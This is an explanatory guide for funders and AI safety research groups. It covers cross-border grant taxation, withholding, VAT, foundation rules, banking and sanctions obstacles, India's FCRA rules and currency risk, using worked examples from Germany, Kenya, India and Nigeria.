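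An American payer generally has to withhold 30% of the US-source income it pays to a foreign person as tax, according to the IRS's *Publication 515*, a guide for payers. Whether a payment counts as US-source depends on what it is for. Pay for services has its source where the person does the work, no matter who pays or where they signed the contract. A grant ordinarily has its source in the country where the payer is based, so a grant from a Californian foundation would ordinarily be US-source.

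A regulation published in the IRS's *Special Rules for Determining Sources of Scholarships and Fellowship Grants* (1995) prevents this in most cases. Scholarships, fellowships and "targeted grants" to a foreign person count as foreign income if they support activities outside the US. A targeted grant must come from a 501(c)(3) organisation or an American government body, and must fund work in the public interest that isn't mainly for private financial benefit. So if the Good Ventures Foundation gives a laboratory in Prague a grant for research there, the US doesn't tax it.

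The definition leaves out some funders that matter in AI safety. The Coefficient Giving Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) organisation and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation is a company, so neither can make a targeted grant. They may still not have to withhold tax, for example if a tax treaty covers the payment or the group itself qualifies for US tax exemption. A group should ask whether tax will be withheld before it commits the full amount.

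The exception also doesn't help Americans abroad. A US citizen who does AI safety research in Berlin has to report the grant on a US tax return, although the payer doesn't withhold the 30%.

### What if the grantee works in the US for a while?

Suppose a Czech researcher has a 12-month, $60,000 fellowship and spends two months at a laboratory in Berkeley. If the fellowship covers the year evenly, $10,000 is for the US stay, and the payer withholds 30% of that, or $3,000. The rate falls to 14%, or $1,400, if she is there on a student or exchange visa and a tax-exempt organisation is funding research or training in the US. Many tax treaties remove the tax.

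If she were a contractor, the payer would normally split her pay between US and foreign sources by working days. Since 40 of her 240 working days are in Berkeley, $10,000 would again be US-source, but the 14% rate wouldn't apply. The 1995 regulation has no such formula for grants. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, an American funder of anthropology, reports the payments that cover a foreign grantee's expenses while she is in the US, and warns that she must file a US tax return.

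When a payer can't tell where income comes from, the IRS treats it as US-source. A grant agreement should therefore say where the work will happen, with dates for any American visit. The payer will also want some of these forms:

- **W-8BEN**, on which a foreign individual confirms her status and can claim treaty relief on a grant. The claim needs a tax identification number, but a foreign one will do.
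- **W-8BEN-E**, the longer version for organisations.
- **Form 8233**, for an individual who claims treaty relief on pay for services.
- **W-9**, for US citizens and residents.

The payer completes Form 1042-S, which reports US-source payments and any tax withheld. The payer needs the recipient's form before paying, because without valid paperwork it generally has to withhold the full 30% from US-source income. If too much is withheld, the grantee can reclaim the excess on a US tax return, but may have to wait until the following year.

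### Income tax and gift tax at home

A group with public-benefit status rarely owes tax on a grant. For one without it, the legal form matters a great deal.

A company normally counts a grant as income but pays tax only on its profit, so a grant that arrives the year before it is spent can be taxed as profit. Suppose an ordinary German company receives €300,000 in December 2026 for work it will do in 2027. If it had to count the whole grant in 2026, it could owe about €90,000 at a combined rate of roughly 30%. It can usually defer the income to 2027, provided the agreement ties the money to that year. A Dutch stichting pays corporate income tax only if it runs a business, and a stichting that is funded by donations and publishes its research freely usually doesn't.

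Germany charges gift tax to the recipient of a donation when either the donor or the recipient is resident there, so a German group can owe it on a grant from an American funder. An association not recognised as charitable can receive €20,000 from each donor over ten years tax-free and pays 30% above that (2026 rates). On a €300,000 grant it would owe €84,000. Recognised charities are exempt. Gifts dedicated exclusively to charitable purposes are also exempt if the recipient can show that it will use them that way, so a young association can argue for exemption while its application for charitable status is pending.

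Dutch gift tax depends on where the donor is resident, so it doesn't apply to a grant from a California donor to a stichting, even if the stichting has no ANBI status. France can charge 60% tax on gifts between unrelated parties but exempts gifts to bodies of general interest. A French association that wrongly assumes it qualifies for the exemption therefore risks owing this tax as well as the fine for issuing false receipts.

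### When a grant is really a sale

Value-added tax (VAT) applies to sales of goods and services, including sales by charities. In 1994 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Dutchman who played a barrel organ in the street owed no VAT on the money passers-by gave him, because they hadn't agreed to buy a performance and the amounts they gave weren't linked to the music. A true grant is free of VAT for the same reason. But a group funded only by grants generally can't reclaim the VAT on its own purchases, so a computer priced at €10,000 before VAT costs a German laboratory in this position €11,900.

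The tax office looks at what the two sides have agreed, whatever they call it. No single feature in this table is decisive.

| | Suggests a gift | Suggests a service |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the results | The group publishes them | The funder gets them privately or first |
| Deliverables | Reports on how the group spent the money | A product the funder ordered, such as software or a test of its model |
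| Ownership of the research | The group | The funder |
| Amount | A budget of expected costs | A market price, paid against invoices |
| If the work fails | The group returns what it hasn't spent | The funder can refuse to pay or claim damages |

Progress reports don't turn a grant into a sale, since they only let the funder check how the group spent the grant. A grant's main purpose can even be a published report. A confidential briefing for the funder's staff is much closer to consultancy. If a project includes both, the group can put the briefing in a separate contract with its own price.

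Mistakes about VAT are expensive because the group may not be able to ask the funder for more money later. Suppose a German foundation pays a Berlin institute €100,000 and the tax office decides that the money was payment for a service. If the contract doesn't mention VAT, the office will normally treat the price as including 19% VAT, and the institute will owe €15,966. The risk is lower with an American funder, because EU rules generally treat research and advice for a customer outside the EU as supplied where the customer is, so EU VAT doesn't apply.

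### Grants to individual researchers

Individuals can't rely on charitable status to exempt a grant from tax. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?*, written for grantees of this group of effective altruism funds, says that many countries tax a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main income. It says many don't require the recipient to declare a grant that only pays for project expenses, such as an event or tuition. EA Funds also lets applicants include the cost of tax advice in their budgets.

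That advice can save more than it costs. In the online discussion *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career*, a researcher in Brazil says the tax lawyer he hired found that his grant was exempt because he owed the funder no services and the funder gained no advantage from the results. Another grantee reported that Sweden exempts a grant only if it arrives as a lump sum, and a third that Australia's exemption covers only full-time students. These are individual accounts, some of them several years old, so they are worth checking with an adviser before relying on them.

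Germany exempts some research scholarships, but the funder generally has to be a public body or a charity in the EU or a closely associated country, and the scholarship can't oblige the researcher to produce a particular piece of work for the funder. Most American grants don't meet these conditions. If the tax office treated €60,000 from an American foundation as a gift, the gift tax would be €12,000.

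For American grantees, a grant is often worth less than a salary of the same size. Self-employed people pay both halves of the US payroll taxes, 15.3% in 2026 against an employee's 7.65%, and have to buy their own insurance. Irregular payments can make this worse. One participant in the discussion received 26 months of pay in one calendar year, and avoided a very large tax bill only by using accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period when a person earns it.

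### Why private foundations need approval first

A private foundation needs IRS approval of its procedures before it gives individuals grants for travel, study or similar purposes. The Tax Adviser explains that a grant made without this approval is a taxable expenditure, as is a foreign grant made with neither an equivalency determination (ED) nor expenditure responsibility (ER).

The foundation applies on Form 8940, which costs $3,500 in 2026 according to the accounting firm RSM. It must show that it will choose people objectively from a large enough group, that nobody on the selection committee stands to benefit, and that it will collect reports on the work. The grant must also be one of three things: a scholarship for study at an educational institution, certain kinds of prize, or money to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or improve a skill. A grant to an independent AI safety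 researcher will usually be the third kind.

If the IRS doesn't reply within 45 days, the foundation can treat its procedures as approved. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* describes a 1981 ruling in which the agency rejected a foundation's procedures after that deadline. The foundation could still pay the remaining instalments of grants it had already awarded, but any renewals would be taxable.

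The IRS's *Determination Letter 202630022* (2026), for example, approved two research fellowship programmes run by a foundation, in which experts judge each proposal's originality, rigour and feasibility. The foundation pays each award to the researcher's academic institution in two instalments and requires detailed progress and financial reports.

Foundations don't need approval to pay consultants for their services. They can also fund a training programme that pays stipends, as long as the programme chooses its fellows independently and the foundation doesn't earmark the money for a named person. Donor-advised funds (DAFs) can fund such programmes too, but they are banned from paying individuals, and the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* warns that they can't get around the ban by sending a university a cheque for a particular person.

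Individuals funded through Coefficient Giving in 2024 waited a median of 22 days for their money after formal approval, compared with 40 days for foreign non-profits. A researcher abroad may therefore receive her money sooner as an individual than through a local association, though she may have less protection.

### A €60,000 grant in Germany

Suppose an American funder offers €60,000 for a year of research in Germany. It can pay the researcher directly, in which case she is self-employed, or pay a tax-exempt association that spends the whole grant on employing her. She is single, has no children, pays no church tax, has no other income or expenses, and has public health insurance at the average rate.

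The figures use Germany's 2026 social insurance rates and income tax scale, which taxes income above €12,348 according to the law as published by IHK München, a chamber of commerce. They also assume that the employer's smaller levies and accident insurance add 2% of salary. All amounts are rounded to the nearest €100.

| | Self-employed | Employed by the association |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | €60,000 | €60,000 |
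| Employer's contributions | None | €11,300 |
| Gross salary | None | €48,700 |
| Her own social contributions | €12,700 | €10,600 |
| Income tax | €9,600 | €6,500 |
| **What she keeps** | **€37,700** | **€31,600** |
| Public insurance | Health and long-term care | Health, long-term care, pension, unemployment, sick pay and accidents |

She takes home €6,100 less as an employee entirely because about €9,100 goes into her public pension, which adds roughly €40 a month to her retirement income. If she paid the same €9,100 into the pension system while self-employed, she would end up with about €31,600 after tax relief, as she would as an employee.

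The rest of the cover then costs her nothing extra. If she falls ill, the association pays her full salary for up to six weeks, and the health insurer pays a large part of it after that. If the grant isn't renewed after a full year, she can claim unemployment benefit of about €1,600 a month for six months. This benefit is valuable because many grants in the field last only a year. If she were self-employed, she could add sick pay from the seventh week for about €360 a year, but she would have no paid holiday and normally no unemployment benefit.

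Self-employment still makes sense for someone who already has savings, expects to move abroad soon or can't find a suitable employer. She should first check whether she has to join the public pension anyway, because Germany requires this of some self-employed people who work mainly for one client.

Funders can also adjust the grant. To leave her with €37,700 as an employee, the association would need about €74,300. An applicant who hasn't decided how she will receive the money should therefore give the funder both budgets.

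## What stops grants reaching groups in the Global South?

A grant can satisfy every American tax rule and still not reach the group's account. A bank may hold or return the transfer, or refuse to open an account for the group. The group's government may require it to get permission before receiving the money. The local currency may also lose most of its value before the group has spent the grant.

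Hardly any AI safety groups in Africa, Latin America or Asia have published accounts of problems with banks, and the other signs are indirect. SFF's 2025 list named a Californian charity to receive the money for the ILINA Program in Nairobi, and AI Safety Brazil joined an American fiscal sponsor, but neither arrangement shows that a bank had turned the group away. Most of the evidence on banking comes from American aid and development charities, some of which send money to war zones. Banks probably worry less about a research group in Nairobi or São Paulo, so the charities' figures may overstate the difficulties such a group faces.

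### How a dollar transfer reaches Nairobi

Suppose a donor-advised fund (DAF) in California grants $25,000 to a research group in Nairobi. The group's Kenyan bank has no account at the US central bank, so it keeps dollars at a large bank in New York, known as its correspondent bank. The transfer then works like this:

1. The DAF's bank takes $25,000 from the DAF's account and checks the names on the payment against sanctions lists.
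2. It pays the New York bank through an American payment system. The instructions for the rest of the journey usually travel over Swift, a messaging network for banks.
3. The New York bank makes its own checks and adds the money to the Kenyan bank's dollar account.
4. The Kenyan bank checks the payment again and may ask to see the grant agreement. It then credits the group in dollars, or converts the money and credits it in shillings.

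A small Kenyan bank may have no correspondent bank in New York and so rely on a larger bank in Kenya or Europe, which adds another set of checks and perhaps another fee.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, states that 75% of Swift payments reach the recipient's bank within 10 minutes (FSB, 2026). But that bank may still take days to credit the account. The board's figures for the previous year show that large payments between financial institutions reach sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia more slowly than other regions (FSB, 2025).

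Questions from banks can delay transfers to non-profits by days, weeks or even months, according to ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in preventing financial crime. Banks often ask questions each time money goes to the same recipient, and they return some transfers without explanation. A group with a monthly payroll should therefore ask for its money well before it needs it.

The sender can pay all the bank charges, split them with the recipient or leave the recipient to pay them. Suppose the Nairobi group pays them all. Intermediary banks deduct $40, and the group's own bank charges $15 and converts the rest at an exchange rate 2% worse than the market's. The fees total $55, while the group loses about $499 on the exchange rate. It would save far more by negotiating a better rate than by persuading the funder to cover the fees.

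Most published cost figures are for smaller payments. Ifrim, in the payments news site The Paypers, puts the average cost of sending $1,000 from one person to another at about 2.6% in 2025, and at more than 4% in sub-Saharan Africa. Flat fees take a smaller percentage of a $25,000 grant. The G20 aims for no route to cost more than 3% by 2027, but the share of routes above that level rose for payments between businesses, which resemble grants more closely.

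Cross-border payments also have fewer routes than they used to. *Global retreat of correspondent banks* used Swift messages from 2011 to 2018 to count the banks still exchanging payments between each pair of countries. *New correspondent banking data*, from the CPMI, a committee of central banks, found that the numbers of relationships and connected country pairs were both still falling in 2018. The number of relationships fell by about a quarter between 2011 and 2022, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* (2026). The decline has since slowed, and the article argues that the bigger problem now is how few banks handle the remaining dollar payments.

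If a Kenyan bank loses its only dollar correspondent, all its customers lose that route for receiving dollars, however good their own records are. A group that depends on American grants should ask a bank which correspondents it uses before opening an account, and keep a second account at another bank if it can afford to.

### Sanctions checks on staff and boards

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps lists of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. Coefficient Giving sometimes asks a foreign group for the names of its key employees and board members so that it can check them against these lists. The banks then run their own checks on the payment.

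A bank that finds a possible match normally pauses the payment and asks for more information. Many matches are false, because a researcher may share a name with someone on the list. The group can usually settle the question faster if it has already collected each person's date of birth, nationality and full name as it appears in their passport.

If the match is real, the result depends on the type of sanction. The bank must *reject* some payments, returning the money to the funder, and *block* others, freezing the money in a special account. The funder generally needs a licence from OFAC to recover blocked money, and the group can't count on receiving it.

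Better paperwork won't help some groups get grants. US sanctions restrict most payments to a few countries, and SFF won't recommend grants to groups in any country the US has declared a foreign adversary. A researcher from one of these countries who lives and works in Nairobi is in a different position, because nationality alone doesn't put anyone on a sanctions list, but she will probably face more questions.

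### Why banks turn away non-profits

De-risking is when a bank closes accounts, or refuses to open them or process transfers, for a whole class of customers it considers risky, whether or not it suspects any particular one. Suppose a small non-profit's account earns a bank $300 a year, but checking its foreign transfers takes ten hours of a compliance officer's time at $50 an hour. The bank loses $200 a year on a customer that has done nothing wrong, and also runs a small risk of a very large fine.

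The Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents non-profits on these issues, commissioned the best available survey. Researchers at George Mason University carried it out, and the network published the results in February 2017. The survey covered US non-profits that work abroad. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* and American Banker's *Another victim of bank de-risking* give the main figures:

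| Experience | Share of non-profits |
|---|---|
| Any banking difficulty | About two-thirds |
| Delayed wire transfers | 37% |
| Higher fees | 33% |
| A bank refused to open an account | 10% |
| A bank closed an account | 6% |
| Problems constantly or regularly | 15% |

The margin of error was 5.4%, which implies a little over 300 responses. Most of these organisations had had problems at some point, but for most of them the problems were occasional, and few had lost an account.

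The survey is almost ten years old and covers the American senders, not the groups they pay. A new association in Lagos may well fare worse, because it has no American head office to argue with the bank on its behalf. Eckert (2018), who did the research for the network's report, told Congress that the problem spreads beyond the US because so many payments use the dollar. So American policy influences how banks elsewhere treat their customers.

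### What the 2023 change to the global standard did

Banks are cautious partly because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In Recommendation 8, FATF tells countries to protect non-profits from abuse by terrorists. Many governments took this as a reason to burden the whole non-profit sector.

The FATF revised Recommendation 8 at its October 25–27, 2023 meeting. The revision was meant to stop countries from applying disproportionate measures, according to Philea's *Revision of FATF Recommendation 8 reflects asks of non-profit and philanthropy sector*. The FATF admitted that misuse of its standards had a "chilling effect" on legitimate charitable work, in a document quoted in the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *FATF Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and Best Practices Paper*.

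The revised standard covers only organisations that meet FATF's definition of a non-profit, broadly those that mainly raise or hand out money for good causes. According to FATF's *Best Practices on Combating the Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations*, countries should assess the risks to these organisations and respond with "focused, proportionate and risk-based measures". The accompanying guidance, FATF's *Best Practices Paper on Combating the Terrorist Financing Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations* (2023), was the first such guidance to include examples of what countries should not do.

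A laboratory that spends its grants on its own research may fall outside the definition, while a group that raises money and funds other people's projects is more likely to meet it. Either can show the guidance to a bank that treats every non-profit as high-risk. But the FATF sets standards for governments. The revision doesn't oblige banks to open accounts, and the bank in the example above would still lose $200 a year.

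### An account in the group's own name

Many new groups face a circular problem. Coefficient Giving can't pay a group that has no bank account of its own, but a bank may hesitate to open one for a group that has no income yet and expects all of it to come from abroad. The group can't use a founder's personal account instead, or have another charity collect the money informally.

AI safety work can also be harder to explain to a bank than a school or clinic. A clerk in Kampala or La Paz may not know why an American would pay for research on whether AI models deceive their users. A one-page description in the local language, with a budget and the names of any known partners, may help more than a long research agenda. The bank will usually also want the registration certificate, the articles and identity documents for everyone who can sign.

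A letter from the funder can show a bank where a group's money will come from. Coefficient Giving generally prefers grantees not to announce a grant until it has paid them, though they may tell trusted colleagues and advisers. A group should therefore ask the grants team before showing the bank its award letter, or request a letter written for the bank.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says charities usually get their money within about 20 business days of approval, but a donor-advised fund's checks can add one to three months. A group that waits for approval before applying for a bank account may have nowhere to receive the money when the funder is ready to pay, so it makes sense to apply early.

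If every bank refuses, the founder may be able to apply to Coefficient Giving as an individual, but she would then have to handle the tax on the grant herself. The other usual option is to use a fiscal sponsor.

### India's permission to receive foreign money

Some countries, including Egypt and Bangladesh, require a group to get government permission before it accepts a foreign grant. These governments' restrictions on non-profits can also make it harder for a group to pass an equivalency determination. India, which has a great many AI researchers, has some of the most detailed rules on foreign grants.

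To receive a foreign grant, an Indian non-profit must either register under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act 2010 (FCRA), which lasts five years, or obtain prior permission for a particular project, as Outlook Business' *Is India Tightening The Rules Around Foreign Capital?* explains. Registration has normally required several years of past work, so a new group usually has to seek prior permission.

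With either kind of approval, a group must first receive the grant in a designated account at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi. It can then move the money to another account for daily use. So a laboratory in Bangalore must give its American funder the details of its Delhi account, even if it does all its other banking in Bangalore.

Since 2020, the Act has also banned recipients from passing foreign money on to another organisation, even one with its own registration. An Indian charity therefore can't take an American grant and regrant it to a small safety group. But it may be able to run the group's work as its own project and employ the team, provided the work fits the charity's approved purposes.

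In June 2026, the government changed the FCRA's rules for the tenth time. The New Indian Express' *New FCRA Rules and the debate over foreign funding* (2026) reports that groups must now choose their purposes from a fixed list and name the states where they will work. The list is divided into religious, educational, cultural, economic and social activities. AI safety research would probably have to qualify as education. Groups already registered have a year to update their registrations to meet the new rules, according to Financial Express' *FCRA 2.0*.

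Several of the other changes matter for AI safety grants:

- **Donors behind a DAF.** A group must report the name, address and email of the ultimate donors when money comes through a DAF or another intermediary. Coefficient Giving makes many of its grants through DAFs, so an Indian group should ask in advance what details the funder will supply. The rule may also cover money that an American fiscal sponsor passes on.
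- **Foreigners in charge.** A group with a foreign national as a director, trustee or other key functionary will ordinarily not get approval, unless that person is of Indian origin. ET Legal World's *FCRA Amendment Rules, 2026* notes that this was previously only administrative guidance, and that the government can still make exceptions. A safety group with a well-known American on its board may have to make that person an adviser with no control over its management.
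- **Minimum spending.** A group that wants to renew its registration should have spent at least ₹1 million of foreign money over the previous two financial years. At ₹90 to the dollar that is about $11,000, so a group that lives on occasional small grants could fall short.
- **Instalments.** A group that receives money in stages under prior permission must show that it has spent 75% of what it has already received before it gets more. It needs an accountant's certificate, and officials verify the work on the ground.

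The last rule can leave a group short of cash. Suppose a group in Bangalore has permission for a $50,000 grant in two equal instalments and spends about $4,170 a month. It can ask for the second $25,000 only after it has spent $18,750. It then has $6,250 left, enough for six weeks, and will run out if the certificate, the visit and the transfer take longer.

A bill before parliament would go further by letting a government-appointed authority take over a group's foreign money, and anything bought with it, when the group's registration ends. This includes when the group forgot to apply for renewal or the government didn't approve it in time. If the group didn't regain its registration within a set period, the authority would keep the assets permanently.

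The State Bank of India supports the bill's aims but has asked for clearer rules. Jagran's *FCRA संशोधन विधेयक 2026* (2026) reports that the bank wants to know how to handle payments that arrive after a registration has ended but before anyone has told the bank. American funders have reason to ask this too, and can reduce the risk of such payments by checking the expiry date on the group's certificate before each one.

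The government introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and it went to a joint committee of both houses on August 12. On December 6, the law minister said the lower house would debate it after the committee finished, according to The New Indian Express's *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report* (2026). The committee may report during the winter session, which runs from December 21 to 30 according to DNA's *NGO-ट्रस्ट पर कसेगा शिकंजा, क्या है FCRA अमेंडमेंट बिल?* (2026).

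### What the naira's fall did to a $50,000 grant

Nigeria devalued its currency sharply twice in eight months. In June 2023 the official rate went from ₦463 to ₦623 per dollar, and the naira kept falling for the rest of the year. On January 30, 2024, the central bank changed how it calculated the rate, and the naira fell another 25% in a day, according to FocusEconomics' *Nigeria* (2024). By February 16 a dollar cost ₦1,537.

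What a group lost or gained depended on the currency in which its grant agreement set the amount. The payment itself can be in a different currency. For example, a funder can promise $25,000 and pay the equivalent in naira at that day's exchange rate.

Suppose a group in Lagos agreed to a $50,000 grant in May 2023 and received half of it at once. The average official rate that month was ₦462.01 to the dollar, according to the Central Bank of Nigeria's *Economic Report* (2023). The table shows the result if the funder paid the other half at the end of 2023, when the official rate was ₦907.11, or on February 16, 2024.

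| | Second half paid at the end of 2023 | Second half paid on February 16, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Amount fixed in dollars** | | |
| First instalment | ₦11.55 million | ₦11.55 million |
| Second instalment | ₦22.68 million | ₦38.43 million |
| Total for the group | ₦34.23 million | ₦49.98 million |
| **Amount fixed in naira** | | |
| Two instalments of ₦11.55 million | ₦23.10 million | ₦23.10 million |
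| Cost to the funder | $37,733 | $32,515 |

With the February payment, the group would get more than twice as much under the dollar agreement as under the naira agreement. The funder would save $17,485 under the naira agreement, even though no one had decided to cut the grant.

Local inflation makes the naira agreement worse. Nigerian prices were rising by 22.41% a year in May 2023. At that rate, they would have been about 16% higher by mid-February, and the second ₦11.55 million would have bought only what ₦9.92 million bought in May. The second dollar instalment would still have bought what ₦33 million bought in May. But inflation sped up, so both estimates of purchasing power are too high.

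The losses were largest for anything priced in dollars, such as cloud computing or a flight to a conference. With ₦11.55 million, the group could have bought $25,000 of computing time at the official rate in May, but about $7,500 in February.

A dollar agreement has risks too. If a dollar had bought 10% fewer naira than at the February rate, a $25,000 instalment would have brought in ₦3.8 million less. A group that pays rent and salaries in a stable currency may therefore prefer to fix its grant in that currency. Coefficient Giving generally prefers to pay grantees in their local currency, but it can usually accommodate another if the group asks in the logistics questionnaire.

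A windfall can also create paperwork. If the Lagos group has a restricted grant and ends up with far more naira than it budgeted for, it may not be able to spend them all before the grant's end date and would then need an extension. Coefficient Giving wants extension requests at least a month before that date. A major budget change may need a formal amendment.

### Official rates and street rates

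In Nigeria, people who couldn't get dollars from a bank bought them at a higher price on an unofficial market, known as the parallel market. A group whose bank converted a grant at the official exchange rate therefore received much less than its dollars were worth on that market.

| Date | Official rate | Parallel rate | Shortfall on $25,000 at the official rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2023 | ₦464.51 | ₦780 | ₦7.9 million (40%) |
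| End of 2023 | ₦907.11 | ₦1,215 | ₦7.7 million (25%) |
| February 20, 2024 | About ₦1,600 | ₦1,795 | ₦4.9 million (11%) |
| End of 2024 | ₦1,535 | ₦1,660 | ₦3.1 million (8%) |

The May 2023 exchange rates come from Harmon's *Exchange rate sells for N632/$1 at official NAFEX market* (2023), and the February 2024 rates come from Menas Associates' *Nigeria* (2024). The two year-end rates come from Nairametrics' *Exchange rate ends 2024 at N1,535/$1 marking a 40.9% depreciation* (2024).

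The gap between the official and street rates affects even groups that don't use the street market. Shops that can't get enough dollars at the official rate tend to price imported laptops at the street rate, so in May 2023 a group that had converted its grant at a bank could pay far more for a computer than it had budgeted. The devaluations hurt anyone who held naira, but they removed most of this loss for groups that received dollars.

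Changing the money on the street is a poor solution because it may be illegal and the group would struggle to produce the records that an American funder needs under expenditure responsibility (ER).

Some banks and payment services convert foreign money into local currency as soon as it arrives, sometimes because the law requires it. Since January 2024, for example, Nigeria has required international money transfer companies to pay recipients in naira. A group should find out whether this will happen before it agrees to a large first instalment, because it can't protect the money from devaluation after conversion.

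### Dollar accounts and smaller instalments

A dollar account is the simplest protection where the law allows one. Nigerian banks offer them to residents as domiciliary accounts. If the Lagos group had put its first $25,000 in one and converted half in May 2023 and the rest on February 16, 2024, it would have received about ₦25 million instead of ₦11.55 million.

A dollar account at a local bank still depends on the bank and the government. The bank may limit withdrawals if it runs short of dollars, and the government can change the rules on conversion. Other countries give groups less choice of account. Brazil has long restricted dollar accounts at local banks to certain kinds of customer, and an Indian group must first receive its grant in the designated account in Delhi. An account in a third country may avoid these limits, but the group may need its home country's permission or have to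 report the account to the tax office.

If the group can't hold dollars, the funder can keep the unpaid part of the grant in dollars and pay in smaller instalments. This works only if the agreement fixes the amount in dollars. Four payments of $12,500 leave less money exposed to a sudden devaluation than two of $25,000, and the two extra transfers cost only $110 at $55 each.

But each new transfer gives a bank another chance to ask questions. A group with little in reserve could lose more from one late payment than it gains from a better exchange rate. For many small groups, quarterly payments are a reasonable compromise if they keep at least two months of salaries in reserve. In India, the 75% spending rule makes frequent instalments unattractive for anyone on prior permission.

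### Payroll firms, regional hosts and fiscal sponsors

An American charity can also hire the group's members through an employer of record instead of making a grant to the group. The group then needs no bank account for salaries. A DAF can't pay individuals, so it has to fund a charity that runs the work.

Payroll firms are expensive for low-paid staff because they often charge a flat monthly fee. At $500 a month for each employee, the fees for two people would be $12,000 a year, or 24% of a $50,000 grant. Coefficient Giving typically limits indirect costs at organisations other than universities to 15% of direct costs, or about $6,500 of a $50,000 grant. A group should ask whether payroll fees count towards that limit.

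The payments must also be genuine wages. India's FCRA generally excludes fees for services provided in the ordinary course of business, so an Indian researcher can normally work for an American charity without registering. A non-profit that labels its grant a consulting fee to avoid the Act takes a serious legal risk.

A regional host is an established charity in a country with better banks, such as one in Kenya that supports a project in a neighbouring country. The host may understand local employment law and have a correspondent bank that already knows it as a customer. But the money has to cross a second border, with another currency conversion and more checks, and the expenditure responsibility (ER) rules on onward grants may apply. An Indian host can't pass on foreign grants.

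An American fiscal sponsor is the most complete solution to the account problem. It can receive the grant in the US, keep it in dollars and send money abroad only as the project needs it. A 7% fee on a $50,000 grant would be $3,500, much less than the payroll firm in the example would charge, although a sponsor that uses an employer of record may pass on that cost too. This is probably the best option for a small team that no local bank will accept.

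The sponsor still has to get the money to Lagos or Nairobi, and its transfers go through the same correspondent banks and sanctions checks. A grant to an Indian non-profit still needs FCRA approval. Sponsorship helps because the sums are smaller, the sender is an American charity with years of records, and a returned payment goes back to the sponsor, which will spend it on the project.

### Can a stablecoin replace the bank?

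A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. A funder can send stablecoins abroad in minutes without a correspondent bank, and the group can keep them until it needs local currency. During the naira's fall, stablecoins would have protected the group's money about as well as a dollar account.

To pay its rent, a group funded in stablecoins usually has to sell the tokens on an exchange and move the proceeds to a bank, and local law may prevent this. Nigeria's central bank banned banks from serving crypto exchanges from February 2021 until December 2023, so a Nigerian group couldn't have relied on a bank to cash out during the first devaluation. In India, a non-profit that took its grant in stablecoins would break the FCRA's rules by bypassing the account in Delhi.

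US sanctions apply to stablecoins as they do to dollars, and some issuers can freeze tokens. The funder must also be able to show who received the money and how they spent it. A group with only a crypto wallet would still need a sponsor before Coefficient Giving could pay for its work.
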